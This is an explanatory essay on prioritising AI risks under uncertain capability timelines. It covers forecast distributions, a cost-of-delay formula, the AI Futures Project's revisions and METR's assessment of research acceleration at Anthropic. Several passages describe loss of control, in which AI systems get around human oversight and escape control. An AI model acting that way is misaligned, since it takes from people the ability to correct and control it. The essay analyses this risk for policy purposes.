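# How uncertainty about future AI capabilities affects which AI risks to address first

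## What is uncertain about future AI, and what makes a risk urgent

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do things that otherwise take human thought. The leading systems today are general-purpose. A single model can hold a conversation, write software, produce images and, when set up as an agent, work through long tasks with little supervision. AI poses very different kinds of risk. Fraudsters already use it to imitate the voices of people's relatives. Economists disagree about whether it will put large numbers of people out of work, and some researchers fear that later systems could permanently escape human control. Governments, companies and charities cannot work on every risk at full strength, so they have to decide which to put first without knowing how capable AI will become or how soon.

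*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which has contributions from over 100 experts, calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data leave people exposed to harm. The dilemma is much more severe for some risks than for others, and we can explain why with fairly simple arithmetic.

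### When, and how far

A *capability level* is what AI systems can do, as distinct from how many people use them or what effects they have. A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a particular capability level. Forecasters are unsure both when AI will reach each level and how high the levels will go. These are separate questions, so someone can doubt that AI will ever match the best human scientists and still expect it to do most office paperwork within two years.

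The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, drew up four scenarios for AI in 2030 and considers them all plausible. Bengio and colleagues use them to show how widely the possibilities range. If progress stalls, AI does in moments some tasks that take people hours, but stays unreliable and needs a lot of human help. If progress slows, AI becomes a useful assistant. If progress continues at its recent pace, AI completes many professional computer tasks that might take a person a month. If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people in cognitive work generally. Each scenario has a precedent. For example, the speed of passenger aircraft rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, while DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially for two decades.

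The OECD's version of the stall, in which gains run out after 2025, has since become harder to believe. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in autumn 2026 that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, add that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Progress could still level off, but at a higher level of capability than in the OECD's version.

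Forecasts also differ in the level of AI capability they refer to. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people at most economically valuable work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, uses roughly this definition, though other people define the term differently. A *superhuman AI researcher* is AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human researchers, even if those humans were the best in the world. *Top-expert-dominating AI*, or TED-AI, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Transformative AI* is AI capable enough to change civilisation. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, suggests a doubling of the global rate of technological progress as one possible mark of it.

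All of these are hard to observe directly, so researchers also track a narrower measure, an AI system's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the system completes at a stated success rate. Bengio and colleagues give a 2025 horizon for software tasks of 2.5 hours at 50% success, but only 20 to 30 minutes at 80%. METR's estimate for one model released that November was already nearly five hours at 50%. A business that cannot tolerate failure half the time should care more about the 80% figure.

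### From a capability to its effects

A capability can exist for a long time before it changes anything outside the company that built it. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate three stages:

- Capability: a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the developer's own offices.
- Deployment: widely used products or workflows include the ability.
- Change in society: the ability begins to have measurable, large-scale effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

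Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will arrive, and economists usually forecast how it will affect the economy. So a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

How long the gaps last is in dispute. *Diffusion*, the spread of a technology into actual use across an economy, was slow for electricity. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Bengio and colleagues report that AI coding assistants came into wide use among programmers within one to four years of release, while medical systems that diagnose as well as people in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and the training of doctors. Electricity's slow spread therefore looks like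 a better guide to AI adoption in hospitals than in software firms.

Economic, privacy and existential risks sit at different points along this path.

Job loss is an economic risk that depends first on whether AI can do most of the tasks in an occupation, and then on how widely businesses adopt it. A copywriter, for example, loses work when AI can write acceptable copy reliably and cheaply and clients switch to it. The early evidence that Bengio and colleagues review shows no effect of AI on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing.

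AI-generated sexual images of a real person, made without that person's consent, are an example of a privacy risk. (Bengio and colleagues treat them as a form of criminal misuse, and leave privacy in general outside their scope.) Realistic image generation already makes this harm possible, and many of the tools are free or cheap and take no technical skill. The harm already occurs, so no forecast is needed to establish that it will, although good data on how common it is are scarce.

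An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. One example is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. This would require systems that can act on their own over long periods and get around human oversight. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI lacked the necessary capabilities but was improving in relevant ones. In November, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that humanity losing control over its future during 2027 was unlikely but a realistic possibility.

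Loss of control and some kinds of misuse can become risks before an AI system is widely used. For example, a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if no one sells access to it. For this reason, several AI companies have adopted *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which they have said they will take stronger precautions.

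### Reading a forecast

A timeline should be given as a spread of probabilities over years, because a single date leaves out most of the information. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published such a spread for TED-AI in early 2026. As Ord describes it, the *mode*, or single most likely year, was 2028, but Kokotajlo saw only a 27% chance that TED-AI would arrive by then. The *median*, the year by which arrival is as likely as not, was 2030. The *80% interval*, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050, leaving a one-in-five chance that the true date falls outside it.

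Arrival cannot happen in the past but could happen very late, so the distribution has a long tail of later years, which puts the median after the mode. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) built the scenario in *AI 2027* around their modal year, although their medians were somewhat later. When the forecasters published new numbers, several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median and wrongly treated the whole gap as a change of mind. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, tried to correct this confusion in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

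Some forecasts are also *conditional*, meaning they assume that some other event does or does not happen first. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. Mowshowitz puts the chance under 50%, "but not so far under". These forecasts sound opposed, but the probabilities behind them may be quite close.

It would help to know whose forecasts to trust. *Superforecasters* are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range, well-defined questions. Sarma and colleagues point out that this skill may not carry over to AGI, and that nobody has a record of forecasting AGI because it has not arrived.

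### What a delay costs

*Lead time* is how long a response to a risk takes to become effective once work on it starts. Sarma and colleagues observe, for example, that retraining programmes and portable benefits for displaced workers require years of legislative and administrative work. *Urgency* is how much is lost by starting a response later rather than now.

Let F(t) be the chance that a dangerous capability arrives within t years. Suppose the response takes L years. If work starts today, the response is ready in year L, and the chance that the capability gets there first is F(L). If work starts after a delay of d years, the response is ready in year L + d, and the chance of being unprepared rises to F(L + d). The delay has therefore added F(L + d) − F(L). Multiply this by D, the damage that being ready in time would prevent:

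expected cost of delay = [F(L + d) − F(L)] × D

Waiting also saves money, and people may learn something useful in the meantime. If these benefits are smaller than the harm from delay, the work should start now.

F reflects both unknowns described earlier. Uncertainty about when AI will reach the capability level in question spreads the probability over many years. Uncertainty about how high capabilities will go may keep F from ever reaching 100%, since AI may never reach that level.

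Ord divides Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast by US presidential term, which makes the sum easy to do.

| Presidential term | Chance that TED-AI arrives in it | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current (to January 2029) | 28% | 28% |
| Next (to January 2033) | 35% | 63% |
| The one after (to January 2037) | 13% | 76% |
| Later | 24% | |

For a response that would be ready by the end of the current term if work began now, a one-term delay raises the chance of being unprepared from 28% to 63%, an increase of 35 percentage points. For a response that needs two terms, the same delay raises the chance from 63% to 76%, an increase of 13 points. If either response would prevent $100 billion of damage (an invented figure), the delay raises expected damage by $35 billion in the first case and $13 billion in the second.

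The harm from starting a response late depends on how likely advanced AI is to arrive during the extra years before the response is ready. Kokotajlo's forecast put most of the probability in the next few years, so a late start would have done the most harm to responses that could be ready in that period. This runs against the common intuition that the slowest jobs should start soonest.

The numbers are only illustrative, because the forecast has since moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the medians for TED-AI forward by about a year and a half. In November, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. An earlier forecast makes it more harmful to delay work that could be ready within months, but it may make it less harmful to delay a ten-year project, which would probably be too late anyway.

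The same formula gives a smaller number for a more cautious forecast. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, and his median is 2038, twelve years out. If a five-year response starts seven years late, its chance of missing the deadline rises from 20% to 50%, or a little over 4 percentage points for each year of delay, compared with nearly 9 for the faster response on Kokotajlo's forecast. The comparison is rough because the two forecasts are of slightly different things, but an eight-year difference in the median only about halves the risk added by each year of delay here. Estimates of D can easily differ by much more than a factor of two.

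The formula gives a late response no value, which is about right when the damage is permanent. For loss of control, the deadline is what Mowshowitz calls the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. If people can repair the damage, a response that comes a year late still does some good, so D should include only the harm done during the delay, plus any harm they can't repair afterwards. Irreversibility makes a risk more urgent mainly by increasing D.

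The gains from waiting are harder to estimate. Sarma and colleagues list some drawbacks of acting too soon: rules that favour large incumbents over start-ups, obstacles to defensive uses of AI, and research that nobody ever pursues. These are real, but diffuse and slow to appear, so they are easy to underrate. People can also use a delay to learn which safeguards work, but they are less likely to resolve the uncertainty about timelines. Ord argues that this uncertainty will probably last until the events happen, and if that is right, waiting for forecasters to agree will achieve very little.

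### Harms already under way, and responses that come too late

The formula does not work for a harm that is already happening. The capability has arrived, so F is 100% now and 100% in ten years. The difference is zero, which would wrongly imply that waiting does no harm. Instead, if a response would prevent an amount h of damage each year, delaying it by d years allows d × h of damage. This calculation does not depend on AI timelines, so a person who expects TED-AI next year and a person who expects it in 2060 should agree on how much another year of AI-made sexual images would harm victims.

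These two sums let us compare an ongoing harm with a pending one, which cannot occur until some future capability exists. A four-year delay adds 4h of damage from the ongoing harm. On the early-2026 forecast, it adds 0.35 × D of expected damage from a pending harm whose response could be ready by January 2029. Assuming the two responses cost the same and we would learn nothing about either by waiting, the pending harm should come first if its damage exceeds about eleven years' worth of the ongoing one. For a response that takes two terms, the threshold is about thirty-one years' worth. Disagreement about when the capability will arrive shifts these thresholds, but it changes the order only for pairs of risks near them.

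Many risks combine a present harm with one that depends on future AI. If the early signs are right, demand for young writers has already weakened, while mass unemployment depends on how capable AI becomes and how widely it is adopted. The two harms may call for different responses, starting at different times.

Even if work on the two-term response in the table starts immediately, the capability has a 63% chance of arriving first. Starting immediately rather than a term later removes 13 percentage points of risk, whereas finding a version that takes one term instead of two removes 35. When the capability is likely to arrive before a slow response is ready, effort is better spent on a faster response, even a cruder one, while work on the slow response continues in case AI takes longer. The alternative is to delay the capability's arrival, and Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a slower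 pace in frontier development.

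## The AI Futures Project's forecasts, from AI 2027 to November 2026

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecast dates several times since it published *AI 2027* in April 2025, and has explained its reasons each time. The dates first moved later, then earlier, and in November 2026 they moved forward by a year or more. Much of that last change is based on a single report, and the public cannot see most of the evidence its writers found most useful.

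### From a story to a simulation

*AI 2027* is a story in dated instalments. In mid-2025 the first AI agents do everyday errands badly. A fictional company called OpenBrain then builds agents that write code well, uses them to speed up its own AI research, and by the end of 2027 has AI that far surpasses people. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on extrapolated trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. Because 2027 was their most likely year (the mode) and their median was later, they thought real events would probably happen later than in the story.

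In December 2025 the group published a simulation, the AI Futures Model, which gave later dates. Its first milestone is the *automated coder*, an AI that a company would keep over all its human software engineers if it had to choose. The group gives Kokotajlo's median for this milestone as late 2029. Eli Lifland, a co-author who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative, had a median of early 2032. The dates were later mostly because the group now assumed, more cautiously, that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

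The model worked roughly like this:

1. Start from AI's time horizon, which METR estimates by giving models a large set of tasks that people have also done.
2. Estimate how quickly the horizon doubles.
3. Decide how long a horizon AI would need before it could replace a company's programmers.
4. Translate that horizon into *effective compute*, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Then project when effective compute will reach the required amount.
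5. Let AI speed up the research. As AI gets better at coding and at choosing experiments, algorithms improve faster, so effective compute grows faster and the next milestone arrives sooner.

A rough calculation shows how much the forecast depends on the second and third steps. Suppose AI in 2025 could do half-hour tasks with 80% success, and an automated coder must do tasks that take a person a year, or 2,000 working hours. The time horizon must then grow 4,000-fold, which is about twelve doublings. At four months per doubling, this takes four years. If the coder must instead do tasks that take a person three years, and each doubling takes five and a half months, it takes more than six years. If twelve doublings are enough and the first takes four months, but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes less than two and a half years.

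*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) concedes that the method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree strongly about how much faster time horizons will double as effective compute grows, and their answers lead to very different dates.

### The revisions of April and August 2026

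In April 2026 the forecasters moved their dates earlier, mainly because METR's measure had risen faster than they expected. METR had published a new version with a steeper trend, and three new models (Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6) continued the fast growth seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. There was also commercial evidence, as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

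By August the forecasters preferred a new method, which measures how much AI speeds up programmers. An *uplift* of 2 means that programmers work twice as fast with AI as without it. They assumed that the gain, which is uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder in May 2028.

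Uplift has a clearer endpoint than the time horizon, but its starting value is hard to estimate. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a judgement between these estimates.

The forecasters also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging, although the same people chose the inputs to all three. The overall change was small:

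| Forecast published | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's median | Main cause of the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | More cautious modelling of early speed-ups |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in METR's time horizon |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue added to the model |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts differ much more than their medians do, even though they had built the model together and were looking at the same evidence. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

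The group also compares real events with its original scenario, *AI 2027*. In April it estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August 70–90% as fast.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The evidence behind the November revision came from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research and development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's methods. Between August 12 and October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from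 Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on METR's method. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the result to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores implied, in which case the company started from a higher level and has sped up less. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the higher figure is the better estimate.

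Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) The data on internal models make that conclusion much harder to defend.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and thought that other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic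 described "signs of life".

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on the 80% figure in particular, because the reasons for it are not public.

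### How a doubling became a forecast of 2027

In their response, published on November 10, Lifland and colleagues took METR's two estimates to mean that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as before. If AI accounts for 80% of one doubling, its effect is 2^0.8, or roughly 1.74, which is close to their figure.

A 1.7-fold speed-up may not sound like much, but it implies a far larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.)

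First, AI progress comes from training models with more computing power as well as from better algorithms. Suppose the two used to contribute equally, one unit each per year. If computing power still contributes one unit, algorithms must contribute three to double the total from two to four, so they have to improve three times as fast. Cotra settles on a range of two to three.

Second, researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. Doubling that rate through labour alone takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

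Third, faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's final estimate is that AI has to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, though she considers much higher or lower figures plausible.

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive, had put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026 at less than 4%. The forecasters noted that the speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They then estimated, in several ways, when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. This milestone is more demanding than the automated coder because it requires AI to replace the scientists as well as the programmers.

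| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line growth in AI's *research taste*, its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up that comes with each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
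| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming that better software alone can keep progress accelerating | Some time in 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The forecasters all settled on 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland changed his forecast more, since his August median for an easier milestone was January 2030.

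The February date deserves the least weight. To get it, the forecasters ran their model many times with different assumptions and kept only the runs that showed a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. By their August numbers, those runs are a small and unusual minority. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later because the remaining runs showed slower growth.

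Filtering like this assumes METR's estimate is correct, but it may not be. Suppose the chance of such a large speed-up was 4% before the report. Suppose also that METR would report roughly a doubling 60% of the time if the speed-up were real and 10% of the time if it were not (the 60% and 10% are invented). The report should then raise the chance to 20%. If METR would make such a mistake only 2% of the time, the chance should rise to about 56%. A reader who could see the redacted evidence would have a better idea of which error rate is closer to the truth.

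The simple extrapolations do not depend on the old model in this way. One assumes only that the recent pace continues without speeding up, and it still gives 2027. So the 2027 forecast can hold without the claim that AI is about to speed up AI research, provided that the recent pace is real and lasts.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the newsletter *Beyond Imitation*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he explains why he has become less comfortable with them.

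One of his objections concerns the computing power that researchers use for experiments, as opposed to the final training of a model. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause but did not rule out faster growth in experimental compute. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

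Doubling experimental compute multiplies software progress by 2^0.45, or 1.37. Overall progress rises by less because it also depends on training compute. In Greenblatt's model, it is multiplied by 1.24. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic has very likely increased experimental compute faster than usual. When AI makes researchers more productive, each can use more chips, so a sensible company gives them more.

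Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, calculates how this changes METR's 80% figure. If compute grows in proportion to the speed-up of labour, the exponents in the formula attribute 55% of the acceleration to labour and 45% to compute. AI's share of the whole acceleration is then 55% of 80%, or 44%.

The argument is good, but the exact figure assumes that Anthropic could expand its experiments as easily as AI expanded its labour. Chips are expensive, and the company also needs them for training and serving customers. If experiments grew by less than labour did, AI deserves more of the credit. AI also deserves some credit for any extra chips that are worth using only because AI writes the code for the experiments.

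A forecast depends on whether the speed-up can continue. A company can move chips from other uses into research for a while, but eventually it has to buy more. If Tadepalli is right, future acceleration depends more on the supply of chips than the November forecast assumes. METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year, although Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

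### Are researchers really ten times as fast?

Tadepalli also doubts that AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers nearly as much as they report. The reports came from informal Slack polls in which staff picked an emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their work. By October 2026, the reported speed-up had reached 12x. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but Cotra noted how well they fitted her estimate of 10x. Tadepalli's earlier analysis had used a speed-up of 7x.

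Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speed-up from AI as one that is worth as much to the company as having employees who do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful.

Tadepalli applies the same idea to the figure of 7. In Greenblatt's formula, working seven times as fast multiplies progress by 7^0.55. To cancel that gain, the company would have to cut its experimental compute by about 91% or its researchers by 98%. The figure for researchers assumes that adding people helps only by the square root of their number, so that it takes 49 times as many people to match a team working seven times as fast. Tadepalli suspects that few people at Anthropic would accept either cut in exchange for the speed-up.

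OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. The same formulas turn these answers into speed-ups:

- Compute: (1/0.7)^(0.45/0.55) ≈ 1.34
- Headcount: (1/0.6)^0.5 ≈ 1.29

Both come to about 1.3, far below 7. Tadepalli calculates that such a small speed-up of labour would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. He expects the true figure to be slightly higher.

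OpenAI asked about giving up the newest AI for an older one, not about giving up AI altogether, so the comparison is less damaging than it first appears. The total speed-up is 1.3 times the speed-up from GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the total is about 2. But for the total to reach 7, GPT-5.2 would have had to make them more than five times as fast, which is above even the factor of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in April with a later model. OpenAI may benefit less from AI than Anthropic does, but a sevenfold speed-up still looks too high.

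There are other reasons to distrust what staff report. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Speeding up coding also differs from speeding up research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers the case in which everything other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If coding used to take half of people's time, making it instant would then only double their output. Tadepalli adds that people who say they are 12 times as productive might hesitate to make the equivalent claim that they are 1,100% more productive.

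His two objections are not fully consistent, however. If AI has made labour only 1.3 times as fast, and Anthropic has increased experimental compute in proportion, software progress should also be about 1.3 times as fast. That is well short of METR's estimate that the overall pace of progress has doubled. So either AI has sped up labour by more than 1.3 times, METR's estimate is too high, or something else is also speeding up progress.

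A lower starting point also delays the forecast less than slower growth does. In Kokotajlo's August calculation, replacing an uplift of 2 with 1.3 adds fewer than two doublings and moves the automated coder's arrival from May 2028 to early 2029. Keeping the uplift at 2 but lengthening the doubling time from five months to ten moves it to early 2030. A single survey provides little evidence about growth. The forecasters warned in November that self-reports may be too optimistic. The one method in their table that relies entirely on such reports already gives the latest date, mid-2028, and correcting for that optimism would probably make it later.

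### Is the acceleration as large as it looks?

The technology writer Ramez Naam has questioned the size of the jump in Anthropic's scores. One reason for doubt is that a company may tune its models to the benchmarks it uses internally, which would make its own index rise faster than an independent one. METR's analysis that includes other developers gives some support to this concern, because it produced a lower figure of 1.4. However, METR also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models less than its rivals do, which would weaken the concern, and the published data do not settle the matter.

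Tadepalli also cites evidence from Google DeepMind. If AI were greatly accelerating the leading companies, DeepMind should have fallen further behind, since observers thought its internal models were weaker. Instead, its new Gemini models have caught up with rivals on public benchmarks. Tadepalli concedes that Anthropic and OpenAI may still be ahead with unreleased models, so the comeback is modest evidence against a large AI-driven advantage. It does not show that progress across the industry is slow.

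The forecasters published their November post quickly and warned of possible errors in the modelling, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They also investigated why their earlier model had been wrong, but reached no strong conclusions. This is a serious gap because the February 2027 date comes from the same model.

Other people also changed their forecasts after METR's report. For example, Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Because many of them were responding to the same partly hidden evidence, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had made their forecasts independently.

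### From AI research to everything else

Tadepalli's most important objection would stand even if METR were right about everything. METR studied progress towards automating AI research, but not whether AI that excels at AI research would soon match the best experts in every other field. People who expect this to take longer often argue that AI will need data from those fields, which will be slow to collect, and METR's report gives no evidence against this.

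The November forecast leaves little time for such delays. The forecasters give roughly even odds of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, so in effect they expect it soon after a superhuman AI researcher.

Recent tests give reason to doubt this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's capability measurements on November 20 using publicly available models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that required judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, also cautions that the acceleration it has measured may not extend to work that is hard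 to check.

The pattern plausibly comes from how companies train their models, which is partly through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much programming. It is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

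The first of METR's tasks also counts against the earlier milestone, because designing good tests is part of AI research, and a superhuman AI researcher would have to do it better than METR's staff. The models were public, though, and companies have stronger ones in-house, so the result is better evidence about what AI lacked in autumn 2026 than about what it will lack at the end of 2027.

The two milestones also matter for different risks. Someone who accepts the 2027 forecast for automating AI research but expects other fields to take another decade has reason to work on loss of control immediately, since AI that runs its own development could escape oversight before it can do every job. The same person would have more time to prepare for job losses among workers such as lawyers and doctors.

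## Expert panels and surveys, and how their forecasts fared

The AI Futures Project's forecasts come from a few people who work closely together. Larger groups of experts have generally expected highly capable AI to arrive decades later. But AI has already reached several levels of capability that these groups did not expect until 2030 or beyond, which is a reason to check how reliable their dates for highly capable AI are.

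### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, began surveying its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to continue monthly through 2028. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they recruited 339 experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. The experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, according to the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The panel also has about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, most of whom earned that title by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament.

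For many questions, panelists give three numbers. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, and gave a lower figure of 9%, with a three-in-four chance that the true share would be higher. This lets the institute separate how unsure each expert is from how much the experts disagree. Across all such questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation to individual uncertainty and 51% to disagreement. So roughly half of the uncertainty would remain even if someone could identify the best forecaster on the panel and use only that person's forecasts.

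The disagreement has little to do with profession. The institute made 408 comparisons between types of expert, and only 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists' reputation for being more sceptical about AI than computer scientists may be largely due to the two groups usually forecasting different things.

Some questions have no objective answer, so the institute asks panelists to predict what the panel itself will say later. In its first results, the institute mistakenly reported a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, when panelists had been predicting what percentage of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030. A panelist who is 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario gives the same answer, 30%, as one who is only 51% sure. The institute corrected its wording after readers pointed out the mistake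 in November 2025.

### An 80% chance and a median of 2050

The panel's eighth survey ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and covered AGI. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
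- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

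The year 2050 is a conditional median, because it leaves out the one-in-five chance that the panel will not agree by 2100. To get the overall chance of AGI by 2050, multiply the two probabilities:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The same calculation works for the other years:

| By | Chance, assuming AGI before 2100 | Overall chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
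| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057. Treating 2050 as the unconditional median therefore makes AGI seem about seven years closer than the experts think it is. These results are approximate because the expert who gave the median probability may not be the one who gave the median date.

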